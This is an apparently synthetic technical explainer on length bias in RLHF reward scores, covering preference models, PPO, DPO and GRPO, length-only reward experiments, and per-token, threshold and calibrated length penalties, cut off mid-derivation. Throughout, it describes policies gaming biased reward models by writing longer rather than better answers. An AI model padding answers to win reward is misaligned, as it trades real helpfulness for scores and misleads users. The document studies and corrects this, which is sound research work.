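# Length penalties, length normalization and post-hoc calibration of reward scores in RLHF

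## Why do reward scores rise with response length, and where can a correction be applied?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons to give any answer a single score, and the language model then trains to write answers that score highly. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher, and language models trained against them write more, often without writing better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists this length bias among the unexpected difficulties of running RLHF. Proposed corrections penalize each token (a word or piece of a word), divide by length, drop overlong answers, or estimate the length effect and subtract it.

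### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Training starts from a supervised fine-tuned model, or SFT model, which has already learned from example answers to follow instructions. The SFT model writes two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x, and a person marks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

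P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline, in which the reward model is often the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a number. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where r is the reward, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, and y_w and y_l are the winning and losing responses to prompt x. The loss falls as the winner's score rises above the loser's.

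In the RL stage the language model in training, known as the policy π, writes fresh answers and the reward model scores them. The policy's parameters change so as to maximize

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and the coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. This penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The best policy under this objective has a closed form: π(y | x) is proportional to π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). The usual training algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which also trains a value function to estimate the expected reward. It updates the policy according to how far each answer's reward is above or below that estimate.

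Suppose that a policy has written four answers to one prompt, with these scores:

| Answer | Length (tokens) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.50 |
| B | 200 | 0.80 |
| C | 300 | 0.95 |
| D | 400 | 1.00 |

D wins narrowly. Under Bradley–Terry, a person would choose D over A with probability σ(0.50), about 62%, and D over C with probability σ(0.05), about 51%. Training can greatly magnify these margins. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the SFT model's odds of writing D rather than A by exp(0.50 / 0.1), or about 148.

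Other methods put the same kind of score to different uses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither a separate reward model nor an RL loop. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy so that the reward becomes β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Putting that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

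−log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_SFT(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_SFT(y_l | x)])

The pairs may come from people, or a reward model may pick them, for instance D as winner and A as loser.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and drops PPO's value function. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of RL techniques for reasoning models, gives GRPO's advantage for an answer as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the four answers above, the mean is 0.8125 and the standard deviation is about 0.195, so the advantages are −1.60 for A, −0.06 for B, 0.71 for C and 0.96 for D. The update makes C and D more likely and A much less likely. GRPO also puts the KL penalty into the loss, whereas PPO usually subtracts it from the reward.

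Best-of-n involves no training. The policy writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score, which here is D.

### The zero point of a reward is arbitrary

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to all four rewards in the table leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by some f(x), which may vary between prompts but is the same for every answer to a given prompt. They show that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. The second result follows from the closed form, because the factor exp(f(x) / β) multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt and cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. GRPO removes f(x) when it subtracts the group mean, and adding f(x) does not change the ranking in best-of-n.

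A reward of zero therefore has no special meaning, and a negative reward does not necessarily mean the answer is bad. Ratios of rewards have no fixed meaning either. D's reward is twice A's in the table, but only about half a percent larger after the shift by 100. Any correction that multiplies or divides a raw score has the same problem. Adding a term that depends on the response's length does change the optimal policy, because the term is not a function of the prompt alone.

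Unlike the zero point, the scale of the reward can affect the policy. Multiplying the reward by a constant c at fixed β has the same effect as dividing β by c (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*), so two reward models that rank every pair alike can still produce different policies. Scales differ widely among models in use. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran five reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of good and bad answers. The average score of the good answers ranged from 0.41 for a model from the Allen Institute for AI to 18.06 for one of the open Skywork reward models. The average gap between good and bad answers ranged from 0.005 to 20.22. A penalty of 0.001 per token would outweigh the reward at the low end of that range and have little effect at the high end.

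### How closely scores follow length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known measurements in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models from Llama-7B, a small open language model, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them under an instruction to be, for example, unhelpful. The researchers sampled eight answers per prompt, computed the correlation between length and reward within each set of eight, and averaged the correlations over prompts.

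| Preference data | Within-prompt correlation of reward and length | Labels matched by always choosing the longer answer | Labels matched by the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Stack | 0.55 | 59.6% | 70% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 63.1% | 80% |

The labels favor length only mildly, since a coin flip would match 50% of them, but the scores favor it strongly. WebGPT's labels favor length the least, yet its scores have the highest correlation with length. This rules out the explanation that the reward models simply reproduce the strength of the raters' preference for long answers.

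To find the cause, Singhal and colleagues tracked the margin between the reward scores of the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed near zero, which suggests that the reward model learned little from most pairs. In the pairs with large positive margins, the preferred answer was usually the longer one. The model's confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer. A fairly small set of easy examples, in which the longer answer happens to be the preferred one, seems to shape how the model scores everything else.

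Balancing the preference data by length did not reliably remove the bias. On WebGPT, removing pairs until longer and shorter winners balanced lowered the correlation between reward and length to −0.13, but it also lowered accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62. The policy then learned the bias from the reward model. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230, and a reward for length alone reproduced most of the measured gain from RLHF.

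Those reward models date from 2023, and developers have since curated their training data against length. Fein and colleagues measured how strongly scores still correlate with length, using 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, with 64 candidate answers to each. The within-prompt correlations were −0.06 for the Allen Institute model, between 0.07 and 0.13 for three Skywork models, and 0.17 for a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. Their average absolute value was 0.10. The prompts and candidates differ from those used in 2023, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the drop from 0.55 and above is too large for those differences alone to explain.

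Other recent figures look higher because they pool answers to different prompts. On the same AlpacaEval candidates, the average pooled correlation was 0.316, three times the within-prompt figure. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training set, reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The longest answer was the chosen one for 30.8% of those prompts, compared with 20% by chance. A prompt that calls for an essay may have high scores for all its answers, including the long ones. Because each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary constant, some of the pooled correlation may not reflect any preference between answers. These constants don't affect the within-prompt correlation, which is also the figure that matters for best-of-n, as Fein and colleagues stress, and by the same reasoning for GRPO, which compares answers only with others to the same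 prompt.

Reward models no longer always favor longer answers. Fein and colleagues gave the five models grade-school math problems, each with a wrong answer and a correct one, and tested the correct answer in a concise version of about 171 words and a padded version of about 477. The DeBERTa model scored the correct answer higher than the wrong one 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was padded. Padding had the opposite effect on the four newer models. The Allen Institute model fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, and the Skywork model that did best on concise answers fell from 84.9% to 71.0%. A length penalty would presumably make this bias worse. The three Skywork models still had slightly positive correlations between score and length on AlpacaEval, so a single reward model can favor longer answers on one kind of prompt and shorter answers on another.

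### Length can be a sign of quality

A longer answer may be longer because it contains a step or a warning that the shorter one lacks. Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize for where it brings more information, and Lamparth and colleagues treat features such as length as partly informative about quality. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, write the score as a sum:

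reward = underlying quality score + bias that depends only on length

The reward model outputs only the sum. Preference data alone cannot determine how to split it, because a feature that accompanies good answers and a feature that makes them good can produce the same recorded choices. In the running example, D is 100 tokens longer than C and scores 0.05 higher, but we cannot tell from the difference in score whether the extra tokens add a needed caveat or repeat the opening paragraph.

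Zero correlation between reward and length is not always the right aim. If the better answers to a prompt are longer, a reward with no correlation to length misses some of the difference in quality. Fein and colleagues aim more narrowly for length to have no effect on the reward when correctness is held fixed. This works for math problems, where anyone can check an answer and then pad it without changing whether it is correct. Advice and essays have no such check, so the size of the correction remains partly a matter of judgment.

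### Where a correction can act

The most direct correction is to adjust the reward model's score before the RL update. A developer can subtract an amount for each token, divide the score by the number of tokens, or multiply it by a factor that shrinks as the answer grows. The policy then trains on the adjusted score, and the reward model itself stays the same.

Developers can also correct for length in the loss. DPO has no separate score to alter, but its loss contains log-probabilities summed over tokens, and developers can divide these by length or add a separate length term. GRPO's loss averages over tokens, and the choice of average determines how much weight each token of a long answer gets. Raising β is a cruder correction because it keeps the policy close to the SFT model in every respect, not only length.

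A training run can also correct for length when selecting samples. It can discard answers that exceed a set length, or that hit the generation limit before finishing, so that they contribute nothing to the update.

Post-hoc calibration corrects scores that a reward model has already assigned, so the model doesn't need retraining. It fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts the fitted value from each answer's score. Huang and colleagues calibrated about 300,000 scored answers in 30 seconds on a single processor.

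Earlier in the pipeline, developers can change the preference data or the reward model. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, for example, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) train the reward model on extra pairs that have similar content but different lengths, or similar lengths but different content. These corrections require retraining the reward model, which someone who downloaded a finished one may be unable or unwilling to do.

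The same bias affects evaluations of these corrections, because the language models that researchers use as judges also favor long answers. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a judge would choose a model's answer over a baseline's if both had the same length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) computes it by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then setting the length term to zero. In the paper's tests, asking one version of GPT-4 to be concise or verbose moved its ordinary win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The regression is fitted to all the instructions together, and Fein and colleagues caution that the adjustment may not hold prompt by prompt, where the effect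 of length varies.

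## How much of RLHF's gain does a length-only reward reproduce?

Singhal et al. (2023) used PPO to train policies with a reward based only on length, and these policies beat the SFT model about as often as policies from ordinary RLHF did. The paper's controls support a narrower reading than the common one that RLHF mostly teaches a model to write more, and they affect how to judge a length correction.

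### The length-only run

All the policies started from fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. To save memory, the researchers used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, with a standard β of 0.04. In ordinary PPO the reward came from the learned reward model. In the length-only run they replaced it with

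r(y) = 1 − |len(y) / L − 1|

where len(y) is the number of tokens in the answer and L is a target length. The reward rises in a straight line to 1 at the target and then falls at the same rate. With WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, an answer of 100 tokens earns 0.64, one of 156 tokens earns 1, and one of 230 tokens earns 0.53. The targets for RLCD and Stack were 120 and 250 tokens. The researchers chose targets that let answers grow without becoming too long, so some human judgment did enter the reward.

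They then generated answers to 500 held-out prompts from each dataset. Twelve simulated annotators chose between each answer and the SFT model's answer to the same prompt. The annotators are prompts to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003, taken from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a toolkit that imitates human feedback. The table gives win rates over the SFT model, with average lengths in tokens in parentheses. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from 50%.

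| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO with the learned reward | 58%* (230) | 58%* (257) | 63%* (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56%* (118) | 59%* (252) | 64%* (98) |
| Longest of 8 SFT samples | 48% (141) | 57%* (249) | 52% (117) |
| Length-only PPO without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58%* (248) | 51% (163) |

The length-only reward reproduced 6 of the 8 points (75%) that standard PPO gained on WebGPT. On Stack it gained 9 points to standard PPO's 8, and on RLCD 14 to 13. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so these figures don't establish which reward is better, and the 75% is a loose estimate. The table also doesn't directly compare the two kinds of PPO. Two policies can beat the SFT model equally often for different reasons. This probably happened on WebGPT, where standard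 PPO more than doubled the average length while the length-only policy added just 18 tokens.

### What the controls rule out

A preference among annotators for longer answers, whatever they contain, can't account for all of the length-only policy's gain on WebGPT and RLCD. To test this explanation, the researchers drew eight answers to each prompt from the SFT model and kept the longest, which adds length without any training. On both datasets, these answers were longer than those of the length-only policy but won much less often.

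On Stack, a length-only reward could reproduce RLHF's gain. Answers from standard PPO averaged 257 tokens and the generation limit was 256, so practically every answer ran to the limit (the extra token is presumably a counting detail). All four alternatives to the SFT model averaged about 250 tokens and won between 57% and 59% of comparisons. The annotators showed no clear preference for PPO with a learned reward model over keeping the longest of eight samples.

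The run without a KL penalty tests whether optimizing for length with PPO always improves answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the answers were much longer than in the ordinary length-only run, but the win rates fell to 53% and 51%, neither significantly above 50%. The KL penalty therefore evidently helped. Singhal and colleagues hypothesize, but did not separately test, that repetitive or degenerate text is improbable under the SFT model and so incurs a large KL penalty, which would push the policy to lengthen its answers with more description instead. If they are right, much of the quality in the length-only run came from the SFT model, by way of the KL penalty.

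In theory, a length-only reward changes the mix of answer lengths but doesn't improve answers of a given length. The optimal policy multiplies the SFT model's probabilities for all answers of the same length by the same factor, so the 150-token answers, for example, are distributed just as they were in the SFT model. The same is true of keeping the longest of eight samples.

The trained policy was far from that optimum. At β = 0.04, the formula raises the odds of a 156-token answer over a 100-token answer by a factor of nearly 8,000, which should put the average on WebGPT close to 156 tokens rather than 118. The gain may therefore be a side effect of partial training, for instance if the policy learned to explain more fully in general. It is also possible that the longest of eight samples is often one that rambles, whereas the length-only reward decreases once an answer exceeds the target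 length. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Non-length reward gain

Win rates depend on who is judging, so the researchers also examined the reward scores themselves. They wanted to know how much of the increase in reward would remain if the policy's answers had not become longer. Their estimate, the non-length reward gain, takes four steps:

1. Sort the answers of the SFT model and the PPO policy into buckets 20 tokens wide.
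2. In each bucket, subtract the SFT model's average reward from the PPO policy's.
3. Average these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers in it from both models.
4. Divide the result by the total increase in average reward.

Suppose that each model has written 100 answers, which fall into only two buckets:

| Length in tokens | SFT answers | Their average reward | PPO answers | Their average reward | Gain within the bucket |
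|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–119 | 80 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 200–219 | 20 | 0.80 | 80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The average reward rises from 0.32 to 0.74, a total gain of 0.42. Each bucket holds 100 answers, so the non-length gain is the plain average of the gains within the two buckets, 0.10 and 0.05. That average is 0.075, or 18% of the total. The other 82% comes from PPO moving 60 answers from the short bucket to the long one, where the reward model gives higher scores anyway.

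The real runs gave these figures:

| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few length buckets contained both SFT answers, which averaged 100 tokens, and PPO answers, which averaged 230. Raising β to 0.12 kept the average PPO answer to 120 tokens and gave more overlap. The non-length share was then 15.1%, but of a much smaller total gain of 0.20. Length still explains most of the increase, though "98% length" is too precise for the evidence. At the higher β, the non-length share was 19.1% on RLCD and 56.5% on Stack. Stack's high share may partly reflect the generation limit, since its SFT answers already averaged 203 tokens and had little room to grow.

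The method also attributes to length the effects of anything correlated with it. If a longer answer scores higher because it includes a needed step, the method counts the increase as length gain. Each bucket also pools answers to different prompts, and each prompt's scores include their own arbitrary additive constant, so a bucket may compare answers to easy prompts with answers to hard ones.

Even when much of the reward gain is unrelated to length, the answers aren't necessarily better. On Stack, more than half of the gain came from within length buckets, yet annotators preferred standard PPO over the SFT model only one percentage point more often than they preferred the longest of eight samples over it. The reward model was evidently scoring something other than length, but this had no visible effect on the annotators' choices.

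### Would other judges have reached the same verdict?

*AlpacaFarm* reports that the simulated annotators chose the longer of two answers 64% of the time, close to the 62% for people. They agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). Replacing them with crowdworkers would probably not have removed the preference for length.

In *AlpacaFarm*, crowdworkers preferred the SFT model's answers to those of text-davinci-003 in 44.3% of comparisons, and PPO on human preferences raised this to 55.1%. PPO also lengthened the average answer from 278 characters to between 496 and 683, depending on the number of training steps. The longer answers still contained invented facts, and *AlpacaFarm* could not determine whether faithfulness or knowledge had improved. The crowdworkers did not evaluate a length-only policy, so it is unknown how much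 of the 11-point gain such a policy would have reproduced.

A later experiment suggests how far length alone can move human judgments. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares GPT-4 answers written under different instructions. People preferred the concise answers to the benchmark's reference answers 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6% of the time. When the researchers matched the reference answers to the tested answers in length, the figures were 29.6% and 56.0%. Matching cut the gap between concise and detailed answers by about half, from 51 points to 26. The remaining gap presumably reflects content that a concise answer leaves out even when its competitor is equally short.

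The same data are a reason for caution about length-controlled win rates. The concise answers had a length-controlled win rate of 35.2%, more than three times the rate at which people preferred them to the original references. Part of that gap is by design, but the statistic may still credit a short answer with information it does not contain.

Public rankings from the period are consistent with models having gained from writing more. When Dubois and colleagues applied length control to the AlpacaEval leaderboard, proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally moved up. The largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF. Length control also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98, although this improvement fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.07).

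Today's judge models differ too much in how they treat length for one correction to suit all of them. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Each model's score is the share of choices for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter answer at −0.12. All five usually chose a complete answer over one that had been cut off, so the judges that favored the unpadded answer were not simply choosing the shorter text.

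*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a much smaller bias, below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. That test used a single rubric and a different measure of length bias, and the paper warns against generalizing from it. Repeating the 2023 experiment could give different results depending on the judge, so anyone who repeats it should first measure how that judge responds to padding.

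### Small models, short answers and newer rewards

The 2023 policies had 7 billion parameters and wrote a paragraph or two. Another hundred tokens can easily add something useful to an answer that short, but they are less likely to in an answer that already runs to several pages. The reward models were also weak. On WebGPT, the learned model was only about 6 points more accurate than always choosing the longer answer. A learned reward with so little information beyond length would struggle to beat a length-only reward in any training run. Singhal and colleagues tried reward models with 13 billion parameters and found them only marginally more accurate.

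The finding is also specific to helpfulness. The researchers trained another reward model on harmlessness judgments, where a brief refusal is often the preferred answer. Among answers to the same prompt, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it did not make answers longer.

No one appears to have published a direct repeat of the length-only run with a preference reward model from 2024 or later. Length remains a problem in newer work. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), answers under ordinary PPO approached the maximum generation length, and *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) addresses the same growth in GRPO runs. This growth doesn't show whether length still accounts for most of the measured gain.

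*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence on newer reward models. On about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, always choosing the longer answer matched human preferences 65.1% of the time, while two Skywork reward models from 2024 matched them 76.7% and 77.6% of the time. The reward models' lead of about 12 points is between the 6 points on WebGPT and the 17 on RLCD in 2023. The datasets differ, but these figures give little reason to think that reward models' lead over the length rule has grown much.

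Chang and colleagues then trained models with GRPO under several rewards, including BLEU, a translation metric that counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, the average score on four instruction-following benchmarks rose by 11.6 points with the smaller Skywork model as the reward and by 10.3 with BLEU. A random reward raised the average by only 1.0 point, and lowered it by 4.3 on the 3-billion-parameter version. Arbitrary RL updates therefore don't produce the gain, but a crude score with some information about content can recover most of it. The experiment had no length-only run, and BLEU carries far more information than a token count because it compares each answer with a good one.

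Mathematics is a closer parallel, because checking the final answer removes any bias in the judge. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained six base models with GRPO, using a reward that didn't depend on the correct answers. It combined a check that the answer was in a valid mathematical format with a length term that peaked at half the maximum length. Going by the paper's average scores, this reward reproduced between 78% and 123% of the accuracy gain from training with correct answers.

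On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format check alone reproduced about 91% of that gain without the length term. The researchers also added a reward that rose steadily with length to the usual reward for correctness. By step 54, 52.9% of the answers were being cut off at the length limit, and accuracy fell sharply.

Most of the ability in these runs seems to have come from the starting model. Before any RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve 94.0% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set, when given 64 attempts at each. After training on correct answers, it could solve 94.4%, and Xin and colleagues conclude that RL mainly made the model better at using what it knew. The same may have happened in 2023 on WebGPT and RLCD, where a reward with no information about quality brought a significant gain only when the KL penalty kept the policy close to the SFT model. Qwen's math models are known to improve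 even under random rewards, which limits the comparison, but the gains from format and length also appeared in Llama and Mistral models.

### Reading a win rate after a length correction

A fall in win rate after a length correction can mean that the answers got worse or only that the judge has less length to reward, and the ordinary win rate cannot distinguish the two. A correction can therefore remove much of the measured gain from RLHF without reducing quality. In one of the 2023 runs, rescaling the reward cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128. The annotators tended to favor length, but they still preferred the shorter answers to those of standard PPO 49% of the time, so the extra hundred tokens had made almost no difference to their preferences.

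Gains that come with length can also reflect other improvements. On RLCD, the length-only policy's 98-token answers beat the SFT model far more often than 117-token answers picked for length did, so they had improved in some way besides length. A correction that returned the policy to the SFT model's 59 tokens might lose that improvement too.

A fairer test compares the corrected policy with a length-only policy whose answers have the same average length. If the judge does not prefer the corrected policy's answers, the learned reward has added nothing that the judge can detect. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, accuracy at matched lengths is better evidence than any judge's preference.

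## How does a per-token length penalty work?

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token of the answer:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α · len(y)

The coefficient α is the price of one token in units of reward. With α = 0.0025, the four answers in the running example score as follows:

| Answer | Length (tokens) | Reward | Penalty | Penalized reward | GRPO advantage before | GRPO advantage after |
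|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.60 | 0.55 |
| B | 200 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.99 |
| C | 300 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| D | 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | −1.65 |

B now scores highest. Going from 100 to 200 tokens adds 0.30 to the reward and 0.25 to the penalty, but the next 100 tokens add only 0.15 to the reward for the same increase in penalty. A longer answer scores higher only if its extra tokens add more than α each to the reward on average. The penalty is the same for a needed caveat and a repeated sentence of the same length, so only r can distinguish them.

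In GRPO, the penalty turns an update that made D more likely into one that makes it much less likely. It can also have a large effect even when α is tiny. Suppose all four answers had earned a reward of 0.80. Only length would then separate them, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel α, so the advantages would be 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive α. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model, subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the effect of the penalty stays proportional to α.

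A developer can subtract the whole penalty at the end of the answer or subtract α as the policy writes each token. The total is the same either way unless the training method discounts later rewards. *Length Value Model* (2026), which describes a model that estimates how much of an answer remains to be written, uses a negative reward at every step and discounts later rewards. With a discount factor δ per token, the total penalty is α(1 − δ^len) / (1 − δ), which is always less than α / (1 − δ). Discounting therefore weakens the penalty on very long answers. At δ = 0.999, the total penalty is about 95α for an answer of 100 tokens and only about 982α for one of 4,000 tokens.

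### The effect under a KL penalty

With both penalties, RL training maximizes

average [r(x, y) − α · len(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

This is the usual objective with r − α · len in place of r, so the closed form for the best policy still applies:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) · exp(−α · len(y) / β)

Each extra token multiplies an answer's weight by exp(−α / β). With β = 0.04 and α = 0.001, that factor is 0.975 per token. Over 100 tokens it compounds to 0.082, so the penalty reduces an answer's weight relative to one 100 tokens shorter to about a twelfth of what it would otherwise be. Sampling from the best unpenalized policy and discarding each answer with a probability of about 2.5% at every token would produce the same distribution.

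In the running example, suppose the SFT model writes the four answers equally often, averaging 250 tokens, and β = 0.1. Without a length penalty, the optimal policy writes D 57% of the time and averages 349 tokens. With a penalty of α = 0.0025 per token, it writes B 49% of the time and D 2% of the time, and averages 193 tokens, fewer than the SFT model.

As with the length-only reward, the penalty in theory changes how often the policy writes 200-token answers but not which 200-token answers it prefers.

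The formula also gives the rate at which answers shorten. For a single prompt, differentiating the average length with respect to α gives

change in average length per unit of α = −(variance of length) / β

Suppose the lengths of answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 50 tokens (a variance of 2,500). At β = 0.04, raising α by 0.0001 shortens the average answer by about 6 tokens. With a standard deviation of 200 tokens, the same increase shortens it by about 100. A single α therefore shortens answers most on prompts where answer length varies most, whether or not those answers have the most padding.

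### Scaling the penalty to the spread of rewards

A fixed α depends on the scale of the reward, which differs enormously between reward models. Singhal and colleagues tied the penalty to the rewards that appear during training:

r′ = r + (1 − len / N) · σ

Here N is a length that the answers should not exceed, and σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in each batch. Multiplying out gives r + σ − (σ / N) · len. At any point in training, the added σ is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect comparisons. The remaining term is the linear penalty with α = σ / N. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would also multiply σ, and therefore α, by ten once the moving average caught up, so the answers would keep the same order.

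The term falls in a straight line from σ for an empty answer to zero at N tokens and keeps falling at the same rate beyond that, so N is not a hard limit. Treating the four answers as a batch gives σ = 0.195. With N = 300, α is 0.00065, and C beats D by 0.950 to 0.935. With N = 400, D still wins by about 0.001.

Using σ can make the penalty large compared with the differences in quality that the policy is supposed to learn. A batch contains answers to many prompts, and differences between the prompts' arbitrary constants increase σ even though they are unrelated to quality. This may partly explain why PPO with this penalty failed to raise the reward at all on two of the three datasets in 2023, but Singhal and colleagues did not test that explanation.

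### Penalties that start at a threshold

A linear penalty favors the shorter of two short answers, even when neither is too long. Some developers apply the penalty only above a threshold. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method for making long answers more factual, uses a maximum length L_m and the width L_c of a zone below it:

| Length of the answer | Penalty term added to the reward |
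|---|---|
| Up to L_m − L_c | 0 |
| Between L_m − L_c and L_m | (L_m − L_c − len) / L_c |
| Above L_m | −1 |

With L_m = 400 and L_c = 200, the terms for A, B, C and D are 0, 0, −0.5 and −1. Their totals are 0.50, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.00, so B wins again. It beats A by its full margin of 0.30, compared with 0.05 under the linear penalty.

The penalty is flat in two ranges. Below the threshold, it doesn't discourage padding a 100-token answer to 200 tokens. Above L_m, it is the same for a 500-token answer as for a 5,000-token one, so it gives no reason to shorten an answer that would still be longer than L_m. The flat range above L_m doesn't matter if generation stops at L_m.

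*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which describes a model trained on tasks with checkable answers, calls a similar rule the standard length penalty. It also puts the linear part in a buffer just below the maximum, and it multiplies the penalty by a strength coefficient that it varies with the difficulty of the problem. A threshold doesn't guarantee stable training. Singhal and colleagues tried a fixed penalty beyond a length threshold and saw convergence failures similar to those with their linear penalty.

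### Penalizing characters when choosing DPO pairs

A length penalty can also affect DPO when a reward model picks the pairs. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a model based on Llama 3 8B on such pairs in three rounds. In each round, they sampled several answers to each of 20,000 prompts from the current policy and ranked them with a reward model. They paired the best answer to each prompt, as the winner, with the worst, as the loser, then ran DPO on all the pairs gathered so far.

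The trained policy wrote much longer answers than the SFT model did, although the within-prompt correlation between reward and length averaged only 0.06. Choosing the extremes of each ranking and repeating the process may have amplified a weak preference. Dong and colleagues then ranked the answers by

r′ = r − 0.001 · (number of characters)

English text has roughly four characters per token, so this is about 0.004 per token. A character count doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so the coefficient is easier to carry over to another model. Counting characters also avoids penalizing languages that the tokenizer breaks into unusually many pieces, but it penalizes long words more than short ones.

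The penalty affects training only by changing which answers are chosen as the winner and loser of a pair. In the running example, the raw scores make D the winner and A the loser. A penalty of 0.0025 per token makes B the winner and D the loser, so DPO lowers the probability of D instead of raising it. A smaller penalty that left D first and A last would have no effect, because the DPO loss does not depend on how far apart the two scores are.

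| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 31.3 | 38.1 |
| Score on Arena-Hard | 29.1 | 22.1 |
| GSM-8K (grade-school math) | 80.7 | 78.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 64.6 | 66.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 62.2 | 60.4 |

The penalty cut the average length of answers by 42%. The model then did better on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, and worse by almost the same amount on Arena-Hard, a conversation benchmark made up of difficult user requests. Arena-Hard did not correct for length in this evaluation, and Dong and colleagues suggest that it favored verbose answers. They also trained a policy with a different reward model that had a stronger length bias. That policy wrote the longest answers of the three. It scored higher than the penalized policy on Arena-Hard, 24.3 to 22.1, but far lower on AlpacaEval, at 20.7.

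This supports their explanation but does not rule out a real loss on difficult requests, where a good answer may need to be longer. The changes on the academic tests were small and went in both directions.

### A length term inside the DPO loss

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, built the penalty into DPO itself. The derivation starts with the best policy under both penalties, given above, and solves it for the reward:

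r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)] + α · len(y) + a term that depends only on the prompt

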